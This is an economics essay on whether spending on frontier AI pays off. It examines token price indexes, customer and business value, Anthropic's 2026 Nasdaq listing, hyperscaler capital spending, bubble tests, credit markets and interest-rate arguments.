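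The estimated 40% annual fall depends on which benchmarks are included. Six of the nine main benchmarks that Zhu could check behaved differently for newer models, perhaps because developers had trained on the questions. Dropping those six hardly changed the ranking of models, but it changed the estimated distances between them and reduced the annual fall to between 29% and 32%. Two of the three estimates without those benchmarks are too uncertain to rule out no fall.

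| Study | What it prices | How it holds quality constant | Fall per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, earlier work | A token | Cheapest model that reaches a set score | 9-fold to 900-fold |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Running a whole benchmark | Compares models with equal scores | 5-fold to 10-fold |
| Roodman | Answering benchmark questions | Cheapest route to a set score | 13-fold |
| Zhu, main index | A token | One ability score from many benchmarks | 40% (1.7-fold) |
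| Zhu, conventional index | A token | Follows each model's own price | 7% |
| Zhu, per completed task | A fixed set of tasks | One ability score from many benchmarks | Unclear |

The last row replaces a figure for the price per completed task that Zhu published in August 2026 and withdrew in November. The calculation requires the number of tokens each model uses per task, and the only counts date from the summer of 2026, so Zhu had to apply them to every earlier month. Some of the revised estimates show the price per task rising, and others show it falling.

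Part of the gap between 13-fold and 1.7-fold comes from how the studies choose and weight models. Epoch AI tracks what a buyer would pay by always switching to the cheapest adequate model, whereas Zhu gives every model on sale equal weight, including ones that few people use. For 56 models with usage data in 2025, Zhu's method gives a price decline of 86% a year, or 95% when the most-used models get more weight. Zhu's main index also begins in 2025, after the period when Epoch AI found the fastest declines. But even the prices of the cheapest capable models in Zhu's data fell by only 37% to 57% a year, so these differences don't explain the whole gap. Prices per token also don't reflect savings from models that need fewer tokens to answer a question.

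A business customer that needs a fixed, easily tested job done and is willing to change models has probably seen prices fall about as much as Epoch AI reports, while one that stays with a single model has seen hardly any decline.

Zhu's main index did not fall between January and July 2026, while chip rents were rising. Higher rents may have offset the savings from better models, but the estimate is imprecise and consistent with anything from a 17% fall to a 32% rise.

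### How long a model can earn money

Fast price declines limit how much a lab can earn from a model before rivals match it. Suppose a lab stops improving its models and its customers keep buying the same amount at the market price for models of that ability. If the price falls 47% a quarter, and running costs fall just as fast, each $100 of income in the first quarter becomes $53 in the second and $28 in the third. The lab's total income over all quarters is $213, or a little over six months of income at the starting rate. If the decline is 32% a quarter, the total is about nine months of income at that rate.

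Anthropic's research and overhead costs in the first half of 2026 also equaled a little over six months of its income after the cost of serving customers. On these assumptions, it would just about recover its costs before its models lost their value. The models would be more profitable if customers bought more as prices fell or found it hard to switch. The calculation still supports treating much of a lab's research budget as a recurring cost of staying in business.

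Competition from open-weight models gives labs only a short time to charge a large premium for new abilities. Epoch AI estimated in June that open-weight models were about four months behind the best closed models, so a lab can charge that premium mainly for what its models have learned to do in the last four months. Tabarrok thinks the threat is smaller than it looks, because closed labs also keep cutting the price of older abilities. But these price cuts help the labs keep customers more than they help profits.

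Customers pay a lot for the newest abilities. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the best models on benchmarks rose 3- to 18-fold a year, because the models were larger and reasoned for longer. It is less clear whether labs can charge more per token for being ahead. In one version of Zhu's estimates, a model one standard deviation better than another sold for about 3.5 times the price in early 2025 and 1.9 times by July 2026. When Zhu dropped the six suspect benchmarks, the premium instead rose from 1.3 times to 1.6 times. These results can't show whether competition is reducing the reward for being first.

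### The last use and all the others

The price of a task shows only what the last use is worth, just as a chip's rent shows only what the chip is worth to the marginal buyer. To measure what customers gain from the other uses, economists draw a demand curve, which gives the quantity buyers want at each price. The area between the curve and the price line is the benefit to users beyond what they pay.

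Suppose nobody would pay $10 for an AI task, and every $1 off the price brings in another 10 million tasks a year. At a price of $2, customers buy 80 million tasks and pay $160 million. The most valuable task is worth almost $10 to its buyer and the least valuable is worth $2, so after paying, customers gain an average of $4 per task, or $320 million. If the price drops to $1, they buy 90 million tasks, pay $90 million and gain $405 million. Sellers' revenue falls by 44% while customers' gain rises by 27%.

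Customers can benefit much less at the same price and quantity. In a second market, they also buy 80 million tasks at $2, but nobody would pay more than $3. They gain only 50 cents per task on average, or $40 million in total. To tell these markets apart, a researcher must find out how much people would buy at prices they have never faced.

In 2025, Avinash Collis and Erik Brynjolfsson estimated the value of generative AI to American consumers by asking how much they would have to be paid to give it up for a month. They offered different people different amounts, and the share who accepted each amount gives a demand curve, even for a free product. The average was about $98 a month, or roughly $97 billion a year across 82 million users. They compared this with the about $7 billion that the main AI companies earned from generative AI in the United States in 2024.

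The $97 billion may overstate what people would pay for AI, because they usually ask for more to give something up than they would pay to get it. The question was also about giving up every AI tool at once. Someone who wants $98 to live without any chatbot might give up ChatGPT for $5, because Claude and Gemini would do almost the same job. The estimate therefore measures the value of having AI at all, whereas a lab's bid for chips depends on the value of having its AI instead of a competitor's. Labs also do not receive the benefit that users get above the price. A large benefit suggests that the AI boom is good for consumers, but it does not show that the companies paying for it will recover their costs.

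### What business buyers get

Businesses can measure value more simply, by comparing the cost of AI with the cost of the labour it saves. Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, estimates that current frontier models complete tasks for about 3% of what a person would cost. The estimate applies to tasks at the limit of the models' ability, where they succeed half the time. Redwood found that this percentage had not risen as models took on longer tasks.

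The saving is much less than 97%, because someone has to check the work. Suppose a task costs $100 when a person does it and $3 when a model tries. If checking costs $20 and a person has to redo half of the tasks, the company spends an average of $70 on people's time instead of $100. It saves $30 by spending $3 on AI, a tenfold return. If checking costs $45, the company saves only $5, and the return is less than twofold. The return depends mostly on how easily a person can spot a mistake, which varies greatly between jobs.

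SemiAnalysis claims a five- to tenfold return, based largely on its own use of AI tools, but this is hard to check. It had used billions of tokens in a week at about $5 per million, so each billion cost about $5,000 and would have to produce $25,000 to $50,000 of value. SemiAnalysis published no measurement of the time it saved. Errors in its kind of work are also often easy to find.

In software, much of the extra activity doesn't seem to reach users. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no matching increase in downloads, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity*. One explanation is that writing code was never the slowest step, and testing, design and approval still take as long as before. Another is that developers are competing for the same users. Each developer may then have a good reason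 to buy AI tools even though the industry as a whole gains few customers, the same pattern as a cancelling bid among labs. Download counts, however, miss software that companies build for themselves and improvements to programs people already have.

McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, a survey of companies, found a similar pattern. Among companies with more than $1 billion in revenue, 40% were expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. But only 37% of respondents reported any effect on operating profit, little changed from 39% the year before. The survey relies on managers' judgement, and a company that passes its savings on to customers would report no extra profit even if AI had made it much more productive.

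Yu, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms*, measured AI use from annual reports instead of a survey, because American law prohibits companies from making false statements in those reports. A language model read the passages about AI and scored each of about 500 large companies from 1 (no use) to 5 (AI at the core of the business). In 2025, 11% scored 5 and another 10% scored 4. Technology companies made up about two-thirds of the heaviest users.

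Profit margins dipped at companies in the early stages of adoption and were higher at companies that used AI heavily, a "J-curve" pattern. Yu and colleagues found no link with revenue per employee, their measure of productivity. They don't claim that AI caused the difference in margins. Highly profitable technology companies may be quicker to adopt it.

A good return on AI could also change a company's profit margin too little for such a study to detect. If a company with $1 billion in revenue spends $1 million on AI and gains $5 million, its margin rises by 0.4 percentage points. The middle half of margins in the sample ranged from about 6% to 18%. The data end in 2025, before most companies had used the agents that drove demand for tokens in 2026.

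These studies are good evidence that some buyers gain far more than they pay, particularly in software, but they don't yet show that the average business does. Chip rents can stay high for a while either way, because companies that are still experimenting pay the same price as those already earning a return.

### What model prices leave out

Some subscriptions cost the lab more to provide than customers pay. In January 2025, Sam Altman said OpenAI was losing money on its $200-a-month subscription because people used it more than expected. Under a flat fee, each extra question is free, so subscribers keep asking until the last one is worth almost nothing to them. Token counts from these plans therefore overstate how much customers value the extra use.

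An AI model sold as part of a bundle has no separate price. In January 2025, Google added its Gemini models to its office software and raised the price of a standard business plan from $12 to $14 a month. It had previously charged $20 extra for Gemini. A customer who pays $14 may value Gemini at $50 or may never use it.

AI labs also use some of their own output. Anthropic uses most of its compute for research and other internal work, which nobody outside the company pays for directly. According to Epoch AI, the value of OpenAI researchers' coding agent use, at the prices customers pay, has recently been doubling about every month. That valuation could be far too high, because researchers who get tokens free will use them for things they would never buy. It could also be too low if the agents speed up research that leads to a much better model.

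A lab may also hold back its most capable model because it is dangerous, expensive to run or more valuable as a research tool than as a product. Price studies include only models that customers can buy. If labs hold back more of their best work, posted prices will understate what their spending on chips has produced, and outsiders won't be able to tell by how much.

Finally, prices don't reflect harm to people who are neither buyer nor seller. Suppose a criminal pays a lab $1 for help writing fraudulent messages and steals $500 with them. The lab's $1 of revenue doesn't include the victim's loss. Evidence on such harms is limited. Polls by Epoch AI and Ipsos in June and September 2026 found no detectable increase in the share of American adults who had experienced a cyber incident, but such polls can miss a small rise and provide little evidence about attacks on companies. The risk of a disaster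 that harms everyone, as in the race models described earlier, is even harder to see in a price because a lab's customers bear only a tiny part of it.

People who don't pay for AI can also benefit from it. In August 2026, 25% of new mathematics papers posted online before peer review acknowledged using AI, up from 4% in April, and 6% credited it with a substantial contribution to the research. If those results are sound, other mathematicians can use them for free, while the labs earn only what the researchers paid for tokens.

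## What financial markets say about the bets

Chip rents and token prices are what customers pay for current use. A share is a claim on all of a company's future profits, so its price also includes a forecast. Investors got their first chance to trade shares in a stand-alone frontier lab when Anthropic listed on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026.

### What a share price adds

Wang and Chen (2026), in *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?*, set out the standard way to value a company. Take the cash it will have left each year after paying for everything, including new chips. Divide each year's amount by

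(1 + *r*) raised to the power *t*,

where *t* is the number of years away and *r* is the yearly return that investors require for waiting and taking the risk. Then add up all the years. If *r* is 10%, $100 due in one year is worth $91 today, and $100 due in ten years is worth $39.

Anthropic sold its shares at $83 each, which valued it at about $1.5 trillion. If it pays shareholders nothing for five years and they require a return of 10% a year, it must be worth $2.4 trillion in 2031. If investors then pay 25 times yearly profit, as for an established technology company, it will need to earn about $97 billion a year. At a profit of 30 cents per dollar of revenue, that takes about $320 billion of annual revenue, four times its annual pace in October 2026. If shareholders require 15% a year, the profit has to reach $121 billion.

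Different beliefs can produce the same price. Investors would expect Anthropic to earn about $97 billion a year if they thought the labs would earn $390 billion in total and Anthropic would take a quarter, or if they thought the labs would earn $195 billion and Anthropic would take half. Rivals' share prices could help distinguish these beliefs, because good news about AI in general should lift every lab, while good news about Anthropic alone should hurt its competitors. But OpenAI is not yet listed, and Alphabet is Anthropic's competitor, supplier and shareholder, so its shares could move either way.

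Either way, the share price reflects only what is left after the lab pays for chips. In an all-pay auction between equal labs, the bids add up to the full value of the prize on average, so a lab's shares would be worth little more than its cash and the equipment it could sell. Anthropic's listing price valued the company at about ten times the cash, short-term investments and available credit it had at the end of September. Investors who bought its shares did not expect competition to use up all of its profits, though they may be wrong.

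### Anthropic's price from May to December

The National's *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price after volatile Nasdaq debut* (2026) reports that the first day's closing price valued the company at about $1.75 trillion, or about $1.27 trillion counting only the shares already outstanding. The larger figure includes shares that employees can still receive, as does the table for every share price.

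| Date in 2026 | Share price | Valuation | What investors had just learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| May | Private funding round | $965 billion | Annualised revenue had reached $47 billion |
| Mid-October | Investors' estimates | About $2 trillion | Revenue was still growing quickly |
| Late October | Investors' estimates | About $1.5 trillion | Some of Anthropic's finances; AI shares were falling |
| Early November | $70–78 (planned range) | $1.3–1.4 trillion | Third-quarter operating loss |
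| 18 November | $83 (listing price) | $1.5 trillion | Orders were about six times the shares on offer |
| 19 November | $111.50 at the opening, $97.17 at the close | $2.0 trillion, then $1.75 trillion | Nothing new about Anthropic's business |
| Late November | $73.85 (lowest) | $1.3 trillion | AI shares fell after Nvidia's chief executive left |
| 3 December | About $121 | $2.2 trillion | Nvidia's chief executive returned |

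Revenue growth can explain most of the rise in Anthropic's valuation between May and October. The May valuation was about 21 times annualised revenue. By the end of October, annualised revenue was about $81 billion, according to finanzen.at's *Where Will Anthropic Stock Be in 5 Years?* (2026). The same multiple would give a valuation of about $1.7 trillion, which is between the two estimates investors made that month. Anthropic had warned that its growth would slow, which is a reason to pay a lower multiple.

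The estimate then dropped by a quarter in about a week, after Anthropic disclosed some of its finances at an investor event. Bad news about costs could justify a cut that large. Compute rose from 48% of revenue in the second quarter to 58% in the third. If other costs settle at 30% of revenue, and compute settles at 50% instead of 40%, profit falls from 30% of revenue to 20%, and the company is worth a third less. But investors were also selling AI shares generally, so the disclosure may explain only part of the drop.

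The listing price is weaker evidence than a market price because the company and its banks chose it, and banks usually set a price low enough to be sure of selling every share. Shares in American listings since 1980 have risen by almost a fifth on their first day on average, according to the economist Jay Ritter's records. Anthropic's rose 17%, though on a day when the wider American market fell more than 2%, according to Gulf News' *Anthropic jumps 17% in biggest Wall Street IPO ever*. Investors ordered six times the available shares, but this probably overstates demand, since investors who expect to receive only part of their order ask for more than they want. The research firm PitchBook had estimated a value of $79 a share.

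Small changes in a long-run forecast can also move a share price a lot. When a company's cash grows at a steady rate *g*, the valuation formula shortens to

next year's cash ÷ (*r* − *g*).

With $60 billion in cash flow next year, a required return of 10% and long-run growth of 6%, the company is worth $1.5 trillion. At 6.6% growth, it is worth $1.76 trillion. Nobody can forecast Anthropic's long-run growth to within half a percentage point, so reasonable investors could have defended either its listing price or its first-day close.

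The later swings are much harder to justify. The shares fell below $83 within four trading days, then rose 64% from their lowest point by 3 December, adding about $850 billion to the company's value. finanzen.at's *Is Anthropic Stock a Buy at $121?* (2026) links the rebound to Nvidia's board reinstating Jensen Huang, who had resigned shortly before the listing. Nvidia supplies some of Anthropic's chips and agreed to buy $10 billion of its shares at the listing price. But a change of management at one supplier can hardly raise Anthropic's future profits by more than half. The main news from Anthropic was a delay. According to MarketBeat's *Anthropic PBC (NASDAQ:ANT) Shares Gap Up* (2026), Amodei said the company would start training its next model in January, at least six weeks late.

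Part of the explanation may be that few shares were available. Anthropic sold 980 million, about 5% of the total including employees' future shares, and many existing holders could not sell yet. When pessimists find it hard to sell or bet against a company, optimists set the price. PitchBook expects 2027 to be the weakest year in its forecast, as existing holders become free to sell in stages. Analysts' opinions also differ widely. MarketBeat lists price targets from $135 to $300, which would value Anthropic at $2.4 trillion to $5.4 trillion.

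### How investors reacted to capital spending

In July 2026, Alphabet reported a record quarterly profit of $112.1 billion and raised its spending forecast for the year by $15 billion. Its shares fell more than 7%, according to The Daily Upside's *Meta, Microsoft and Amazon Test Limits of Investor Appetite for AI Spending* (2026). At Alphabet's October market value of roughly $3.8 trillion, a 7% fall is about $270 billion, or 18 times the extra spending. Even wasting all $15 billion could not alone explain the fall. Investors may have expected bigger budgets in later years or been worried about something else. The record profit may have included large paper gains on Anthropic, whose valuation more than doubled that spring.

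The reaction in late October was larger. The four hyperscalers lost $900 billion of market value in one day after reporting third-quarter results, according to Business Standard. Alphabet fell 13%, Amazon 7% and Meta 6%. A fall in buyers' shares when results arrive is a sign of mistaken bids, but this one is hard to attribute to AI spending alone because the companies announced their spending, sales and cash flow together. Alphabet's cloud revenue had grown more than twice as fast as Amazon's, yet its shares fell almost twice as far, so investors were probably reacting to something besides AI spending, most likely Alphabet's slowing search revenue. Alphabet also plans to raise $85 billion by selling shares, and Meta is considering a $95 billion sale. Investors often see a share sale as a sign that managers think the price is high.

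Economists use event studies to separate such causes. They estimate how much a company's shares would have moved with the market that day and treat the rest as the reaction to the news. With enough announcements, they can fit

unexplained return = *a* + *b* × capex surprise + *c* × profit surprise,

where a surprise is the gap between the announced figure and analysts' forecasts. If *b* is negative, investors dislike extra spending even when profits are as expected. The four hyperscalers make only 16 such announcements a year, sometimes on the same day. Strong demand also tends to raise both spending and profit, which makes *b* and *c* hard to tell apart.

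Older studies covered more companies. John McConnell and Chris Muscarella found in 1985 that shares in industrial companies usually rose when the companies announced larger capital budgets and fell when they announced smaller ones. Oil exploration was an exception. In the late 1970s and early 1980s, oil companies' shares tended to fall when they raised their exploration budgets, which suggests that investors thought the companies were already drilling too much. The hyperscalers' shares have recently behaved more like the oil companies', but a few announcements are not enough to establish that.

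The July reporting dates allow a cleaner test, because Alphabet reported about a week before Microsoft, Meta and Amazon. If investors thought Alphabet's higher budget would take customers from its rivals, the rivals' shares should have fallen that day relative to the market. If they thought the money would mostly go to suppliers, Nvidia's shares should have risen.

### Why shares fell while chip rents rose

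Shares in the neocloud CoreWeave fell more than 38% in the month to 23 October, according to The Straits Times, while H100 rents were still rising. These movements can be consistent, because a rent is the price of using a chip now and a share price depends on what chips will earn over the coming years.

Suppose a data centre costs $10 billion, lasts six years and earns $3.5 billion after running costs in its first year. Investors require 10%.

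| First-year income | Yearly fall in income after that | Value today |
|---|---|---|
| $3.5 billion | 10% | $12.3 billion |
| $3.5 billion | 30% | $8.2 billion |
| $3.85 billion | 30% | $9.0 billion |

The data centre in the last row starts with 10% more income than the one in the first, but it is worth about a quarter less and no longer covers its cost. Investors who saw a $750 billion building programme could reasonably expect rents to fall faster once the new capacity opened, as happened in shipping.

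Debt enlarges the effect on shares. If a company has $100 billion of assets and owes $70 billion, its shares are worth $30 billion, and an 11% fall in the value of the assets cuts the value of the shares by about 37%. Companies that have already leased their chips at fixed prices gain nothing from higher rents until those contracts end, while companies still building may have to pay more for hardware.

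### Tests for a bubble

Economists usually define a bubble as the part of a price that expected profits cannot justify. Wang and Chen propose five ways to look for one: mapping which companies depend on AI, comparing prices with estimated value, searching for unusual price patterns, measuring hype, and checking whether capital spending can pay for itself. They specify the data and hypotheses for such a study but do not run it. They rely on other people's evidence to conclude that AI is a real technological revolution with "localized bubble dynamics."

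Their payback check is simple enough to try. Yearly revenue should be at least

capital spending ÷ useful life + running costs + *r* × capital invested.

The Straits Times puts Microsoft's and Amazon's combined AI revenue at $60–70 billion a year and their 2026 capital spending at around $400 billion. If the equipment lasts six years and investors require a 10% return, the companies would need $107 billion of revenue a year to justify that one year's spending, before running costs. Current AI revenue is well short of that, but some of the equipment serves ordinary cloud customers, and most of it has only begun to earn. Whether the companies earn that return therefore depends on how fast revenue grows, which people disagree about.

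Other tests look only at prices. They estimate *δ* in

price today = *δ* × price yesterday + a random change.

If *δ* is 1, past price rises don't predict later ones. If *δ* is above 1, each rise tends to make the next one bigger, as happens when people buy because the price is going up. A test flags a possible bubble when *δ* is clearly above 1 for a while.

But a new technology can produce the same pattern without any speculation. *Technology Fundamentals and False Bubble Detection* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) simulated stock markets in which a new technology raised profits for a time and every price was justified. The standard bubble test should have flagged 5% of these markets by chance, but it flagged 93% or 100%, depending on the price measure.

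Chen and colleagues then tried to remove the technology's effect from the Nasdaq index. They measured how the index had moved with productivity, patents and spending on information technology from 2006 to 2019, and tested for a bubble in the part of its later movement that those three could not explain. They found no sign of one between 2020 and 2025. The same method gave a weak sign of a bubble at the peak of the internet boom, from December 1999 to March 2000, but that sign disappeared when they changed the comparison years.

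This result is less reassuring than it looks, because the test counts investment as a sign of value and so cannot detect overinvestment. In Chen and colleagues' 2006–2019 data, a 1% rise in IT spending went with a 2.1% rise in the index. By that rule, a 20% jump in spending would justify a 48% higher index, even if companies were only spending to match one another. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a boom can raise their technology measures, and they treat the result as a limit on how much speculation remains, not as proof that there is none. The standard test, without the adjustment, also found no sign of speculation in the AI years, although the data end before the rises and falls of 2026.

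Sarkar and Wells (2026), in *Is There an AI Bubble?*, tested the daily share prices of 12 companies separately. Their test allows for prices swinging more widely in some periods than in others, which can distort the results of older tests. For 2022 to 2026, an older test found signs of a bubble in 11 of the 12 companies, while theirs found them in six. Their test also found continuing bubbles in Alphabet, the chipmaker TSMC and the memory maker Micron that began in September or October 2025, but none in the Nasdaq as a whole. A speculative boom in a few companies could easily fail to show up in an index of thousands.

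Micron had some of the strongest bubble signals, but memory prices were also rising steeply, so its share price may have risen explosively because its expected profits did. Sarkar and Wells give two sets of dates for a bubble in Nvidia: November 2023 to September 2024, and January to August 2024. Two months after the later end date, Nvidia's shares reached $147, up from about $18 at the start of 2023, so the "collapse" was only a pause in the rise. The test's threshold would flag about a tenth of ordinary stocks, so roughly one of the 12 companies could be a false alarm.

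Wang and Chen explain why better statistics would not solve the problem. Every test compares a price with an estimate of what the price should be, so a mismatch can mean that either the price or the estimate is wrong. The economist Eugene Fama called this a joint test. Anthropic's $1.5 trillion valuation is fair if investors require a 10% return and its profit reaches $97 billion in 2031, but far too high if profit reaches only $50 billion. Nobody can observe that profit until 2031, and even then it will show only whether the bet paid off, not whether it was reasonable.

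Past booms give a rough idea of the odds of a crash. Robin Greenwood, Andrei Shleifer and Yang You found in a 2019 study that when the shares of an American industry had doubled within two years, they fell by at least 40% within the next two in about half of the cases. Average returns afterwards were not unusually low, because the industries that kept rising made up for the crashes. Buying after such a rise could therefore be sensible even with a one-in-two chance of a crash.

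### Borrowing and insurance against default

The hyperscalers issued about $17 billion of bonds in 2024, $109 billion in 2025 and $194 billion in the first half of 2026, according to The Straits Times. Lenders were evidently willing to supply the money, but bond prices mostly reflect the chance of a very bad outcome, while share prices also reflect how good the other outcomes could be. Suppose a company owes $50 billion, and its assets will turn out to be worth either $200 billion or $40 billion. Its lenders get back $50 billion in the first case and $40 billion in the second. If the good outcome improves to $300 billion, shareholders gain another $100 billion and lenders gain nothing.

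The credit ratings of the richest companies reveal little about AI. Alphabet, for example, could waste a year's capital spending and still repay its lenders from advertising profits. Oracle is a better test, because it has borrowed heavily to supply OpenAI under a contract worth around $300 billion. The Daily Upside reports that Moody's rated Oracle two steps above "junk", the category of risky debt that many funds avoid, and warned that it might lower the rating. S&P Global had cut its own rating to one step above junk in June. Moody's estimated the direct debt of Oracle, CoreWeave and the four hyperscalers at roughly $460 billion. That figure probably leaves out deals such as the $27 billion that Meta arranged for its Hyperion data centre through a separate company.

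Investors can also insure against default with credit default swaps. The buyer pays a yearly fee, and the seller covers the loss if the company fails to pay its debts. The fee is roughly

yearly chance of default × share of the debt that lenders would lose.

If lenders would lose 60% of their money in a default, an insurance fee of 1.5% a year implies a 2.5% chance of default each year. Sellers of the insurance also charge extra for bearing the risk, so the true chance is usually lower.

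Weekly trading in swaps on seven AI-linked companies rose from about $2 billion in July to more than $9 billion in September. This is only weak evidence of fear, since every trade has a seller who accepts the risk. Banks that lend more to AI companies also buy more swaps to insure those loans, so some of the increase would have come from the borrowing. A rise in swap fees would be stronger evidence.

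### What interest rates should show if AI transforms the economy

Interest rates offer a way to ask about AI without guessing which company will win. In a 2023 essay, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *AGI and the EMH*, argued that long-term interest rates should already be high if investors expected AI to transform the economy soon. The standard theory is that

real interest rate ≈ impatience + *γ* × expected growth + yearly risk of extinction,

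where the real rate is the rate after inflation and *γ* measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value to people as they get richer. People who expect to be much richer later see less reason to save now, so borrowers have to offer them more. People who expect to die soon have little reason to save either.

With impatience of 1%, *γ* of 1 and growth of 2%, the real rate is 3%. If investors instead expect growth to jump to 10% after 15 years, the rate on a 30-year loan should be about 7%, the average of 3% for the first 15 years and 11% for the last 15. But 30- to 50-year real rates were low when Chow and colleagues wrote, so they concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely within those decades or markets were badly underestimating it.

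Several economists dispute that faster growth from AI would raise interest rates. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) summarises a model in which growth rises from 2% to 11%, yet the rate on safe loans falls to near zero. The extra return that investors demand for holding shares rises from 6% to more than 20%. PIMCO, a large bond investor, argues in *Does AI Raise or Lower Neutral Rates?* that AI might lower rates because people may save more as a precaution and may expect healthier government finances. Someone who fears losing a job to AI has a reason to buy safe bonds even if the economy is about to boom.

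Another objection, in Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025), is that economic growth "is not really one thing". If AI brings cures for diseases instead of more of what people already buy, an extra dollar might lose little of its value. The extinction half of the argument is also doubtful, because people who think disaster is probable may still save in case they survive. The savings race in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*, however, pushes rates up, as Chow and colleagues predict.

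Andrews and Farboodi (2025), in *What Does the Market Really Think About AI?*, found that yields on 10- to 30-year US government bonds, the returns the bonds pay at their current prices, typically fell by more than a tenth of a percentage point around major AI model releases in 2023 and 2024. In the standard theory, which they explain in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025), this means that investors lowered their growth forecasts or thought extreme outcomes less likely. The finding rests on only 17 releases, and yields stayed lower for weeks, long enough for other news to affect them.

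Björkegren (2025), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, added open-weight models to the analysis and found that long-term yields moved in opposite directions after open and closed releases. The combined effect of all releases may therefore be small. The finding also suggests that investors care about who will profit from a model as well as how capable it is, so the difficulty with share prices applies to yields too.

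Low interest rates would not show that the labs are overbidding, even if Chow and colleagues are right. Their argument concerns AI that changes the growth of the whole economy. The $97 billion a year that would justify Anthropic's listing price is about 0.3% of America's annual output, so the company could earn it without any visible effect on interest rates.
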